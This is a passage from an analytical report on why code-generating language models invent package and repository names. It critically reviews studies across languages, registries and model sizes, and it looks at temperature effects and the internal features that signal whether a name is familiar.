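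As they expected, Spracklen and colleagues found that all 16 models invented more packages on recent prompts than on older ones. One sentence in the published paper gives the higher rate to the older data, but the rest of the passage contradicts it, as do the figures in the paper's first version. In that version, WizardCoder 33B has a rate of 14.59% on recent prompts and 14.01% on older ones, and the gap for GPT-4 Turbo is 0.63 percentage points. The average increase was 10%, which must be a relative figure if the gaps were anywhere near this size.

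Churilov also found a higher rate for the 2023 set, with every model and both kinds of prompt. Across all five models, the rate rises from 2.28% to 3.10% for Stack Overflow questions (a relative increase of 36%) and from 4.79% to 5.44% for package descriptions (14%).

The gap is at least as large in relative terms in 2026 as it was in 2024, although the newer models' training data extends well past 2023. The training cutoff therefore cannot explain the 2026 gap. It was a natural explanation in 2024, when some models' training data included little or nothing from 2023, but if it had been the main cause, adding that material should have shrunk or closed the gap.

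One possible explanation is that older tools have had longer to accumulate tutorials, answers and example code. A package that became popular in 2018 may have more coverage than one that became popular in 2023, even in data collected in 2025.

How the prompts were selected may matter just as much. The best questions from all the years before 2023 were drawn from a much larger pool than the best from a single year, so they probably concern more general problems. Packages that were popular in both periods went into the older set, which therefore got the most established packages, the ones any model can recall. The 2023 set was left with packages that had risen in the rankings, some of which may have existed for years.

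If selection explains the gap, the comparison is partly a test of popularity, and models do invent more when the subject is somewhat less popular. But both sets cover relatively popular subjects, so the modest difference between them does not show how steeply the rate rises for rarer ones.

### New projects with many users

Spira and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked models to fetch very new projects by name. They compared ten trending repositories from 2025 with five from 2013 to 2018. Six models answered each request 100 times without web search.

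The first address in the answer had the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the recent repositories and 0.9% of the time for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never named the right owner. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent repositories, with an error rate of 72%, while both Gemini models were wrong every time. The highest error rate on an old repository was 19%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on *You Don't Know JS*, a series of books about JavaScript.

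The researchers think the cause is the training cutoff, and most of the exceptions are consistent with that. Opus 4.5 always named the right owner for the two oldest of the ten recent projects, which date from January and February 2025. The speech model VoxCPM fits less well, because it appeared in the second half of 2025, yet three of the six models named its owner, OpenBMB, in 35–77% of their answers. These models may have inferred the owner from the name, since OpenBMB also publishes MiniCPM.

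The recent projects each had between about 8,000 and 51,000 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Models evidently still make mistakes about a popular tool if it became popular too late for the training data to reflect it.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the old projects were also far more popular. They had between 184,000 and 343,000 stars, so even the least popular had more than three times as many as the most popular recent project. A 2016 project with 20,000 stars would have been a fairer comparison. Popularity may explain some of the 92-point difference, but it alone would hardly explain why so many combinations had no correct answer.

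Naming a project's owner is also harder than naming a package, because an owner's name is often arbitrary. A programming request usually gives more clues to the right package, and several packages may do the job. The 92.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models invent packages for recent tasks.

### Old tools with few users

The repository test leaves out the kind of tool that many niche developers depend on, one that has existed for years and never attracted many users:

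| | Many users | Few users |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the training cutoff | 0.9% wrong owners | Not tested |
| Close to the cutoff or after it | 92.4% wrong owners | Not tested |

The test of cloud functions provides some data for the upper right cell, since some of its rare functions were old and little used. GPT-4o's 33% rate of invention there suggests that old, little-used tools cause serious trouble. But in those tasks the package was already in the program and usually only one function would work, so the model could not use a popular alternative instead.

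No published experiment appears to have measured package hallucinations across packages of all levels of popularity. A good experiment would use tasks that only one package can perform, and would compare packages of similar age with very different numbers of downloads. It would also count how often each package appears in an open training set, as Jain and colleagues did for functions. For now, the claim that models invent packages most often in niche tasks rests on the results for functions and on the general finding that models recall things better when they appear more often in training data.

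There also seem to be no comparable results for models from late 2026. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and later ones may well do better. For example, all ten of the recent repositories predate the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2. Repeating the test with that model would show how well it recalls moderately popular projects that predate its cutoff, and so how much of the original gap came from the cutoff.

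## Less-used programming languages and the size of their registries

Small language models invent packages more often in Rust and Ruby than in Python and JavaScript. A natural explanation is that models are trained on much less code in some languages than in others. The Stack, an earlier version of the code collection that Jain and colleagues used, holds about 480 GB of JavaScript, 190 GB of Python and 40 GB of Rust, according to figures cited in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026). But the measured rates also depend on how researchers extract names from code and on how many names each registry already contains.

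### Four languages compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares eight open models in four languages. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular packages in each language, had GPT-4o-mini turn their descriptions into programming tasks, and asked the models which packages would be useful. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was neither in the registry on 4 March 2026 nor in the standard library that comes with the language. The table shows the mention-level rates.

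| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 35.6% | 30.0% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 12.6% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 1B | 24.1% | 33.7% | 53.9% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 12.1% | 14.6% | 28.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 8B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.1% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.2% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
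| Average | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |

Every model did worse in Rust than in Python or JavaScript. When the researchers asked for complete programs instead of lists of packages, Rust again had the most invented references, almost as many as valid ones. Krishna and colleagues had also found in 2025 that the rate of invention varies with the language.

JavaScript fits the coverage explanation less well. The Stack contains two and a half times as much JavaScript as Python, yet four of the eight models did worse in JavaScript, three did better and one had the same rate in both. This may be because npm has about five times as many packages as PyPI, so each package may have less code.

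Standard-library modules do not appear in the registries, so counting them as real packages also changes the measured rates. Without this correction, the pooled rate for Python would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%, because Python programs use many standard modules. The rate for Ruby would have risen only from 38.2% to 40.4%. Older studies without the correction can therefore understate the gap between Python and a less-used language.

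The tasks differed across the four languages, though. The 1,000 most popular packages make up a larger share of a small registry than of a large one, so the Rust and Ruby tasks may have involved relatively obscure packages. If so, part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks.

The ranking changed when the researchers planted nonexistent names in the requests. Ruby then had the highest rate for all eight models and Rust the lowest, which the researchers attribute partly to Rust's strict naming conventions. However, the models also named more real packages in Rust, which lowers the rate. Mistral 7B made more nonexistent references in Rust (1,361) than in Ruby (1,220), yet its rate was lower in Rust (46.6% versus 76.6%). Five of the eight models made more nonexistent references in Rust than in Ruby, so the lower percentages are weak evidence that models resist planted names better in Rust.

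### The Rust study

Zheng and colleagues studied only Rust, using larger models and 2,794 tasks. Of these, 1,001 were popular Stack Overflow questions, 793 came from documented functions in ten well-known GitHub projects, and 1,000 came from the descriptions of popular crates. Six models answered every task: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and OpenCoder.

A parser, a program that picks out the parts of code, found 48,494 crate references in the answers. Zheng and colleagues compared the names with a list of crates from crates.io, the crates that come with Rust and its compiler, and alternative names from project files. Of the references, 10,779 (22.23%) were not on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of unlisted references, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%. The three open models averaged 20.79%, slightly below the commercial models'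 23.34%.

Larger models were no better. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. In a statistical test on the six Qwen sizes, size explained less than 1% of the variation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly worse with 236 billion parameters (21.9%) than with 16 billion (18.5%).

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, had no clear effect either. When Zheng and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5, the rate for the largest Qwen model stayed between 20.65% and 21.10%. But Spracklen and colleagues found that high temperatures sharply increased the rate in Python. At the highest settings, the open models named more nonexistent packages than real ones.

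Zheng and colleagues suggest that models are trained on too little Rust for extra parameters to help. They draw the same conclusion from the weak effect of temperature, and propose that training data coverage matters more in Rust than a model's design or settings.

#### What a reference does in Rust

A reference to a crate in Rust source code does not download anything. Suppose a program contains this line:

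```
use serde::Serialize;
```

The compiler looks for `serde` among the crates that the project already depends on. If it is not there, the build stops with an error, even if crates.io has a crate of that name. To get the crate, the developer has to list it in a separate file called `Cargo.toml`:

```
[dependencies]
serde = "1.0"
```

Rust's package manager, Cargo, reads `Cargo.toml` and downloads the crate when it next builds the project. The build may also run code from the crate before the program starts. An invented name in source code is an early sign of trouble, but it leads to a download only if a person or coding agent adds it to `Cargo.toml`. Python import lines don't download anything either, as the earlier example of a ModuleNotFoundError shows.

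#### Real modules counted as invented crates

Many of the names that Zheng and colleagues counted as hallucinated belong to real parts of Rust. By their count, 45.47% of the hallucinations were modules that the code used as if they were separate crates. The most common name, with 1,086 occurrences, was `thread`, a module in Rust's standard library. A model that writes `thread::spawn` without first importing the module has omitted an import rather than invented a package.

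Some of these references may not even be mistakes. The following code is correct:

```
use std::thread;
thread::spawn(|| println!("hello"));
```

The first line imports the module, and the second uses it by its short name. The parser treated a word before `::` as a possible crate name, and Zheng and colleagues do not describe a step that removes names the program has already imported. Without such a step, the parser would have counted `thread` in the second line as an invented crate. It would also have counted `duration`, the second most common name, because correct Rust programs often import the standard type `Duration` and then write `Duration::from_secs`.

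The list of common names also contains signs of faulty text processing. Five of the top ten are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, each of which is the name of a standard Rust type in lower case with a `t` in front. Probably the saved answers represented a tab as `\t`, and the parser dropped the backslash but kept the letter. These five names account for 1,348 supposed hallucinations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may have mistaken other words for crates, but they don't estimate how often.

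If 45.47% of the hallucinations in the main test were real modules, the rest would make up about 12% of all crate references instead of 22%. This estimate is rough because the breakdown by type seems to cover more answers than the main test. It includes 13,332 occurrences even after modules are removed, while the main test had 10,779 hallucinations in total. The remaining names may also include other parsing errors.

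#### Names close to real crates

Zheng and colleagues counted the edits separating each remaining name from the nearest real crate's name, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a character. Of the occurrences, 86.48% were within five edits of a real name, and 40.78% were within two. About a third lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models mostly produce slight variations on real names. But five edits can turn any five-letter name into any other, so a short name will often be close to some crate by chance. One of their examples, `myenum`, is one edit from the crate `tyenum`. `MyEnum` is also an obvious name for an example type, so the parser may have found a type in the program, not an attempt to name a crate. `HttpResponse` is likewise a common type name.

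Spracklen and colleagues found that only about half of the invented Python names were within five edits of a real package's name. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Python study counted each distinct name once and the Rust study counted every occurrence. A few frequent names or parsing errors can therefore greatly change the Rust figure.

Different models often made the same module errors. More than half of the distinct modules in this group came from at least two models, compared with a quarter of the other names. Among the other names that appeared more than ten times, 38.9% clearly matched names from elsewhere, such as `winuser` from Windows. This suggests models sometimes carry names over from languages and systems they have seen more often.

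#### Does size help in Rust?

The explanation that models see too little Rust for size to help predicts that larger models should do no better in other tests of Rust either. The four-language comparison found the opposite, with an improvement in all three families that it tested in two sizes:

| Family | Smaller model | Rate in Rust | Larger model | Rate in Rust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 1.3B | 49.1% | 6.7B | 44.8% |
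| Gemma | 1B | 39.9% | 4B | 18.5% |
| Qwen | 1.5B | 63.1% | 3B | 33.7% |

The models in this comparison had to list packages, so the researchers did not have to guess which words in a program were crates. That makes it a better test of whether the models knew real names. However, the smaller Qwen model gave much longer lists, and its longest lists contained a higher share of invented names. When the researchers calculated the share of invented names in each answer and averaged those shares, Qwen improved less, from 39.8% to 25.6%, and DeepSeek got worse, from 35.4% to 45.7%. Gemma still improved, from 28.5% to 17.0%.

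Jain and colleagues' results also count against the explanation, because larger DeepSeekCoder models did much better on rare cloud functions, even though thin coverage made those functions harder. And if knowledge of Rust crates had determined the rates in the Rust-only study, a model with half a billion parameters would be unlikely to do better than Claude 4 Opus. Parser errors, or habits that all the models share, would more easily explain why size had no effect. The Rust study is therefore poor evidence about coverage, although the four-language comparison still shows that small models have more trouble with Rust than with Python.

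### How a crowded registry hides errors

Studies of package hallucination usually check only whether a name exists. If a model guesses a wrong name and somebody happens to have registered it for another purpose, the guess counts as correct. The measured hallucination rate is therefore

```
measured rate = wrong-name rate × unowned share
```

The wrong-name rate is the share of package references in which the model doesn't name a suitable package. The unowned share is the proportion of those wrong names that nobody has registered. A registry check detects only the unregistered names, so if 10% of a model's references are wrong and a fifth of the wrong names are registered, the measured rate is 10% × 80%, or 8%, and the other 2% go undetected.

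A larger registry should have a smaller unowned share, because more of the plausible names are taken. As an example, take Churilov's counts of the names on npm and PyPI. Suppose that models choose their wrong names at random from 20 million plausible ones, that all the registered names are among those 20 million, and that models are wrong equally often in both languages:

| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---:|---:|
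| Registered names | 4.2 million | 857,000 |
| Share of plausible names with an owner | 21.0% | 4.3% |
| Unowned share | 79.0% | 95.7% |
| Wrong-name rate | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Measured rate | 4.7% | 5.7% |

JavaScript looks one percentage point better even though the models make just as many mistakes. The size of the difference depends on the figure of 20 million plausible names, which is arbitrary. If there were fewer plausible names, npm would contain a larger share of them and the difference would grow.

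Spracklen and colleagues provide some evidence of how often a wrong package name belongs to a real package. They searched other languages' registries for 76,489 distinct names that models had invented in Python answers, and found 6,705 (8.7%) on npm but only 181 (0.2%) on crates.io. They interpret the matches as confusion between languages, in which a model recommends a JavaScript package for a Python program. Some may also be coincidences, since npm has so many names. Either way, the names found on npm would have passed a registry check if the models had written them in JavaScript answers.

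By this measure, npm hides about 9% of wrong names and crates.io hides almost none, so part of the gap between JavaScript and Rust may come from the size of the registries. In the four-language comparison, the average rate was 23.4% in JavaScript and 38.2% in Rust. If models were wrong equally often in both languages and crates.io hid nothing, npm would have to hide 39% of wrong names to produce that gap. The true figure for JavaScript could well be higher than 9%, because wrong names in JavaScript answers probably resemble npm packages more than invented Python names do. But it would have to be more than four times as high to explain the whole gap, so models probably make more mistakes in Rust.

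Churilov's recheck also found a higher share of registered names on npm than on PyPI. Of the names that were missing from the study's older package lists and reached the live check, 77 of 613 on npm (13%) and 84 of 1,851 on PyPI (5%) already existed when the models wrote them. Neither percentage directly estimates how many wrong names go unnoticed because a package with that name exists, since some of these may have been the right packages and any wrong names on the older lists were excluded before the live check.

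### Why JavaScript and Python changed places

All 14 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in both Python and JavaScript in 2024 invented packages at a higher rate in JavaScript. When Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, all five had higher rates in Python.

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---:|---:|
| **2024 study** | | |
| Average of all models | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
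| GPT-4 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| **2026 study** | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The size of the registries may contribute to the gap in 2026, but it cannot explain the reversal. npm was already about nine times as large as PyPI in 2024. Its size would have hidden more errors then too, so the true difference in 2024 was probably larger than the measured one. PyPI has since grown, which should have lowered Python's measured error rate.

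Crowding also probably doesn't explain the whole gap in 2026. The five newer models averaged 5.3% in Python and 2.4% in JavaScript. For crowding to produce this difference in the example above, there would have to be about 7 million plausible names instead of 20 million, and 60% of them would have to be registered on npm.

Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming convention better than Python's. Python package names can be single words or words joined by underscores, dots or hyphens, and they often differ from the names in import lines. This variety gives a model more chances to produce a plausible but wrong name. This may be part of the explanation, but Churilov did not test it. PyPI treats hyphens, underscores and dots as equivalent, so a model that only confuses these characters still gets a name that exists. Python's conventions were also much the same in 2024, so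 the explanation works only if models have improved much more in JavaScript than in Python.

The 2024 results show some signs of such an improvement. The gap between Python and JavaScript was 2.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.2 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for GPT-4 Turbo. On prompts from package descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo already did better in JavaScript, with a rate of 2.57% compared with 3.29% in Python. Its overall rate was higher in JavaScript because of the Stack Overflow questions, where its rate was 5.58% in JavaScript and 4.07% in Python.

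How the two studies collected package names probably matters a great deal here. Many JavaScript questions concern the language itself or the web browser and need no package. The 2024 study asked a follow-up question about useful packages, which led models to name some anyway, while Churilov's method let them leave packages out. Churilov's published rates imply that each model referred to packages less than half as often in JavaScript answers as in Python answers. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo made about 69% as many references in JavaScript as in Python. The newer models may have named mostly familiar JavaScript packages because nothing prompted them to suggest others.

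Two problems with import lines, both limited to Python, may also have raised the Python rates in 2026. A JavaScript program normally imports a package by its npm name, but a Python program may import one by a name that differs from its registry name. The gap remained after Churilov removed the common mismatches, but that step missed rarer ones. A name also stayed on the list of suspect names if any answer had tried to install it, so correct import lines with that name may still have counted as errors.

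The four-language comparison avoids these differences because every model was asked for a list of packages in both languages, and the results were corrected for Python's standard library. Four models had a higher rate in JavaScript and three had a higher rate in Python. These models are much smaller than Churilov's, so there may still be a real difference between the languages in larger models, but the reversal between 2024 and 2026 is not good evidence that models have become more accurate about npm than about PyPI.

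## How an invented name is put together and why it repeats

When a model has only weakly learned a package's name, it writes a name based largely on patterns it learned from common packages. The result looks real because its parts come from real names. These patterns also explain why a model often repeats the same wrong name, and why several models sometimes invent the same one.

A model can list real and invented packages in the same answer. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request to Llama 3.1 8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. The answer included real packages, such as `cffi`, and packages that did not exist.

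### Likely text and correct text

Language models make more mistakes when the correct answer is unlikely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding sentences in a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The right answer doesn't depend on whether the sentence makes sense. One of the unlikely sentences ended with "a bridge of their owl", where most readers would expect "own". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. Some errors replaced an unlikely sentence with a similar but more likely one.

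Reasoning helps but doesn't remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 solved 47% to 92% of a similar cipher task, depending on how likely the answer was. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the effect to models learning by predicting the next token.

A well-known fact can also displace a rarer one that shares most of its wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how a model ignores the few words that set the rarer fact apart and answers with the common fact instead. Spira and colleagues found what looks like an example when they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a recent project with a name similar to Oh My Zsh, a very popular tool for customising the command line. In 98 of 100 answers, the model gave the address of Oh My Zsh itself.

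### A worked example: `tabula` and `tabula-py`

The Python package tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files. Its install name and import name differ:

```
pip install tabula-py
from tabula import read_pdf
```

On PyPI, the name `tabula` belongs to an unrelated package that formats text tables. Its last release was in November 2012, according to Schipper's *Slopsquatting* (2026). People also confuse it with tabula-py, whose *FAQ* includes instructions for users who installed the wrong package.

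Suppose a developer asks for the install command, and the model has already written `pip install tabula`. It can now end the line or add something. Most Python packages have the same install name and import name, so habit favours ending the line. Any memory of the real command makes `-py` more likely by some factor. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the model's probabilities:

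```
probability of an ending = (habit × memory factor) / (sum of these products)
```

The numbers below are made up.

| Ending | Habit | Faint memory | Probability | Strong memory | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (`tabula`) | 90% | × 1 | 76.3% | × 1 | 4.3% |
| `-py` (`tabula-py`) | 2% | × 10 | 16.9% | × 1,000 | 95.3% |
| Anything else | 8% | × 1 | 6.8% | × 1 | 0.4% |

The faint memory makes the right ending about eight times as likely as it would be from habit alone, but the wrong name is still the most likely answer. Memory would have to favour `-py` by a factor of more than 45 to change that, because habit favours `tabula` by 90 to 2. Multiplying habit and memory is a simplification, since a real model doesn't store them separately. It is a reasonable one because models add up scores before converting them to probabilities, and adding to a score multiplies the odds.

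If the PDF package's install name had been `tabula`, the model would probably have got it right just by following its usual pattern. So a rarely mentioned package is a bigger problem when its name is also unexpected. If nobody had registered `tabula`, the same guess would have been a package hallucination instead of the name of a real but wrong package.

It is unclear how often models make this mistake. Raj and Sahu's detector flagged `tabula` four times, but it also scanned import lines, where `tabula` is correct.

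### Where the wrong names come from

Spracklen and colleagues searched other languages' registries for the names that models had invented in Python answers. They also counted the edits between each name and the nearest package on PyPI, and looked for the names among deleted packages.

| Invented Python names | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 or 2 edits from a real package | 10,263 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 edits | 29,025 | 37.9% |
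| 6 or more edits | 37,207 | 48.6% |
| Exists on npm | 6,705 | 8.7% |
| Exists in one of eight other languages' registries | 663 | 0.9% |
| Deleted from PyPI | 133 | 0.17% |

The bottom three rows overlap with the top three, because every invented name has a nearest neighbour on PyPI wherever it came from.

#### Near misses and distant inventions

Few of the invented names are simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that names many edits apart probably have no common theme, but edit distance doesn't reliably show where a name came from. For example, `cv2` is the import name of the package `opencv-python`, yet the two are 11 edits apart.

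An invented name can also be close to a registered one by chance, as with the Rust names. PyPI and npm now hold so many names that 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented in Churilov's study were within two edits of a registered one, so Churilov stopped using a limit of two edits.

#### Other languages and deleted packages

R had the most matches after JavaScript, with 293. Rust had fewer, even though its registry is much larger. Chance matches would be more common in a larger registry, so some of the invented names probably come from R, which people often use for the same kinds of data analysis as Python.

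Few of the invented names belonged to deleted packages. Spracklen and colleagues had expected such packages to explain a sizable share of the inventions, since a model could have learned their names before they disappeared. They used old download records to find 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but were gone by January 2024. Only 133 of them appeared among the invented names. This may be because packages that disappear are mostly obscure ones that models rarely recall.

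#### Informal names

Some wrong names may come from the informal names people use in tutorials and forum posts, which Churilov suggests become a strong signal in the training data. Developers speak of Haystack, a framework for building applications with language models, but its PyPI name is `haystack-ai`. Schipper found that `haystack` on PyPI is an old tool for searching a program's memory. Similarly, a search library that developers call Faiss is available as `faiss-cpu`, while the package called `faiss` has had a single release, in 2019. Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong names come from informal ones.

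More coverage doesn't necessarily help in these cases. A tutorial may give the install command once and then use the informal name or import name many times, so each new tutorial like this could reinforce the wrong name more than the right one.

#### Web addresses and owners' names

In Go, a package's name usually includes the web address where its code is kept, so it is easy to see which part of a name a model gets right. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models correctly placed many Go packages on GitHub but invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote. Thousands of packages share the site name, so only the rest of the address identifies a particular package.

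When the models that Spira and colleagues tested didn't know who owned a recent GitHub project, they often used the project's name as the owner's name too. This is a sensible guess, since NumPy is at `numpy/numpy` and the web framework Django is at `django/django`. All six models did this, and it happened in 40 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project. These guesses made up 46–47% of the addresses from the GPT models, 15–38% from the Gemini models and 10–16% from the Claude models.

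Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the addresses named a real GitHub user or organisation with no connection to the project. Claude Opus 4.5 attributed one project to Anthropic, its own developer, in all 100 answers, and another in 96. Five of the six models also sometimes wrote a placeholder such as `username`, which at least shows the reader that something is missing.

### Why ignorance gives stable answers

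A model often invents the same name again when given the same prompt. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, never for 39%, and between one and nine times for the other 18%.

A model that hasn't learned the right name can still assign a high probability to one particular name. In the `tabula` example, one wrong answer has a probability of 76%. If the request doesn't suggest a particular name, the probability is spread over many options and the answers vary.

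When two models have the same gap in their knowledge, one may repeat a single invented address while the other gives many different ones. For one recent project, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong address in 98 of Spira and colleagues' 100 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's most common address appeared in only 9. One model gave 91 different addresses for a single project.

#### The effect of temperature

Repetition also depends on the temperature setting. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most likely option. The table applies this to the faint-memory example, treating "anything else" as one option.

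| Temperature | `tabula` in one answer | `tabula` in all ten answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 25% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when models wrote code and 0.01 when models were asked which packages were needed or useful. If the repetition test used the same settings, this could explain much of the split between names that always came back and names that never did. At 0.01, a model that received the same question about useful packages would give almost the same answer each time. But when the question was about code the model had just written, that code could change between runs, and the invented name could disappear as a result.

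The 43% figure may therefore be too high for everyday use, where the temperature is usually between 0.7 and 1. The 39% of names that never came back might have reappeared with more attempts, because a name with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has a 60% chance of being absent from ten answers in a row.

#### Why discarding unlikely tokens does not help

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to reduce inventions by stopping models from picking unlikely tokens. They tested three common methods:

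- Top-k keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability.
- Min-p discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one.

The hallucination rate rose by 1.16% on average. The `tabula` example shows how such a filter can make hallucination more likely. One min-p setting discarded every token less than 30% as likely as the top one. With `tabula` at 76.3%, the cutoff would be 22.9%, so the filter would discard the correct ending, which has a probability of 16.9%. If these tests also used a temperature of 0.01 for the package questions, the filters would have made little difference there, because the model would almost always have picked the top token without them.

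#### Larger models and reasoning

Models can also repeat errors other than invented package names, and at temperatures above the very low range. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

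Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% of the time with it on. Matches became more likely for both models on all five sets of questions tested. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but the increase in matching remained when Althoubi compared only problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

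Neither study tested them, but if package names behave the same way, better models will invent fewer names and repeat a larger share of those they do invent.

### Names that several models share

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. In 2026, Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models had invented. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that models have become more alike.

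Suppose five models each write the same invented name ten times. Each model also invents ten names that no other model uses and writes each of them once. Of the 51 distinct names, 50 (98%) come from only one model, but the shared name accounts for 50 of the 100 mentions.

Churilov's results have a similar pattern. The 104 shared names were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. A few names that every model invents often can exist alongside many that only one model invents. The 81% figure counts each distinct name once, however often it appears.

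The groups of models also differed. Most of the 16 models in 2024 were small open models that invented many names, while the five in 2026 were all fairly strong. The two figures therefore don't show whether overlap has grown.

For each pair of models, Churilov also calculated what proportion of the names invented by either model were invented by both. The average was 22%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest proportion, at 34% (344 of 1,005 names). The two Claude models shared only 18%, although they come from the same developer.

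#### Why models agree

Churilov suggests that models invent the same names because they learn from the same tutorials and extend the same naming conventions too far. Of the 104 names, 54 were a single edit away from the name of a registered package, and these accounted for 58% of the shared mentions.

Four of the shared npm names, including `@ember/service`, belong to Ember, a framework for web applications. The part before the slash is a scope, and only its owner can register npm names that begin with it. These four names accounted for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names. However, Ember supplies these modules inside its main package, so a program that imports `@ember/service` is correct, as Schipper points out. Only an attempt to install it as a separate package would fail. Churilov excluded correct import names in Python but not in JavaScript, so most of the shared npm mentions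 may be correct code.

Different models also often give the same answers about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts for other models to answer. The 13 models chose the intended answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

How often models make the same mistake depends a lot on the kind of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, while having the same developer added only about two percentage points. But these were multiple-choice questions with only a few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open questions and a stricter test, and found much less agreement. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only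 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Naming a package is more like answering an open question, although naming conventions narrow the choice.

Raj and Sahu found that in 85 cases where Llama 3.1 8B failed to produce an answer without suspicious names, Llama 3.3 70B also failed in 71 (84%). They attribute this to the models' common origin, since some invented names appeared in both models' answers. However, the 70B model could fail by inventing a different name, and many prompts were designed to provoke inventions. Raj and Sahu did not test a model from another family, so the 84% doesn't show that related models are more alike than unrelated ones.

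The prompts behind the 104 shared names mostly covered popular topics, so it is also unclear how often models would invent the same names in niche tasks. An obscure package has few tutorials that could spread an informal name, but naming conventions apply to any package, so models that have never seen the right name may still make the same guess.

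## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know the tool

Missing knowledge explains why a model gets a package name wrong, but not why models often give a name instead of declining. One explanation is that a name can look familiar enough to switch off a tendency to decline. Another is that training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Both may be true, since training also produces the tendency to decline.

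### Signals of familiarity inside a model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name feature responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-name feature responded to Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and to "Turquoise Submarine". The same features separated known from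 unknown names for all four kinds of name.

To test whether these features affect a model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while putting 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's influence from the model's weights, it declined far fewer than before. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a name it had originally declined to answer about.

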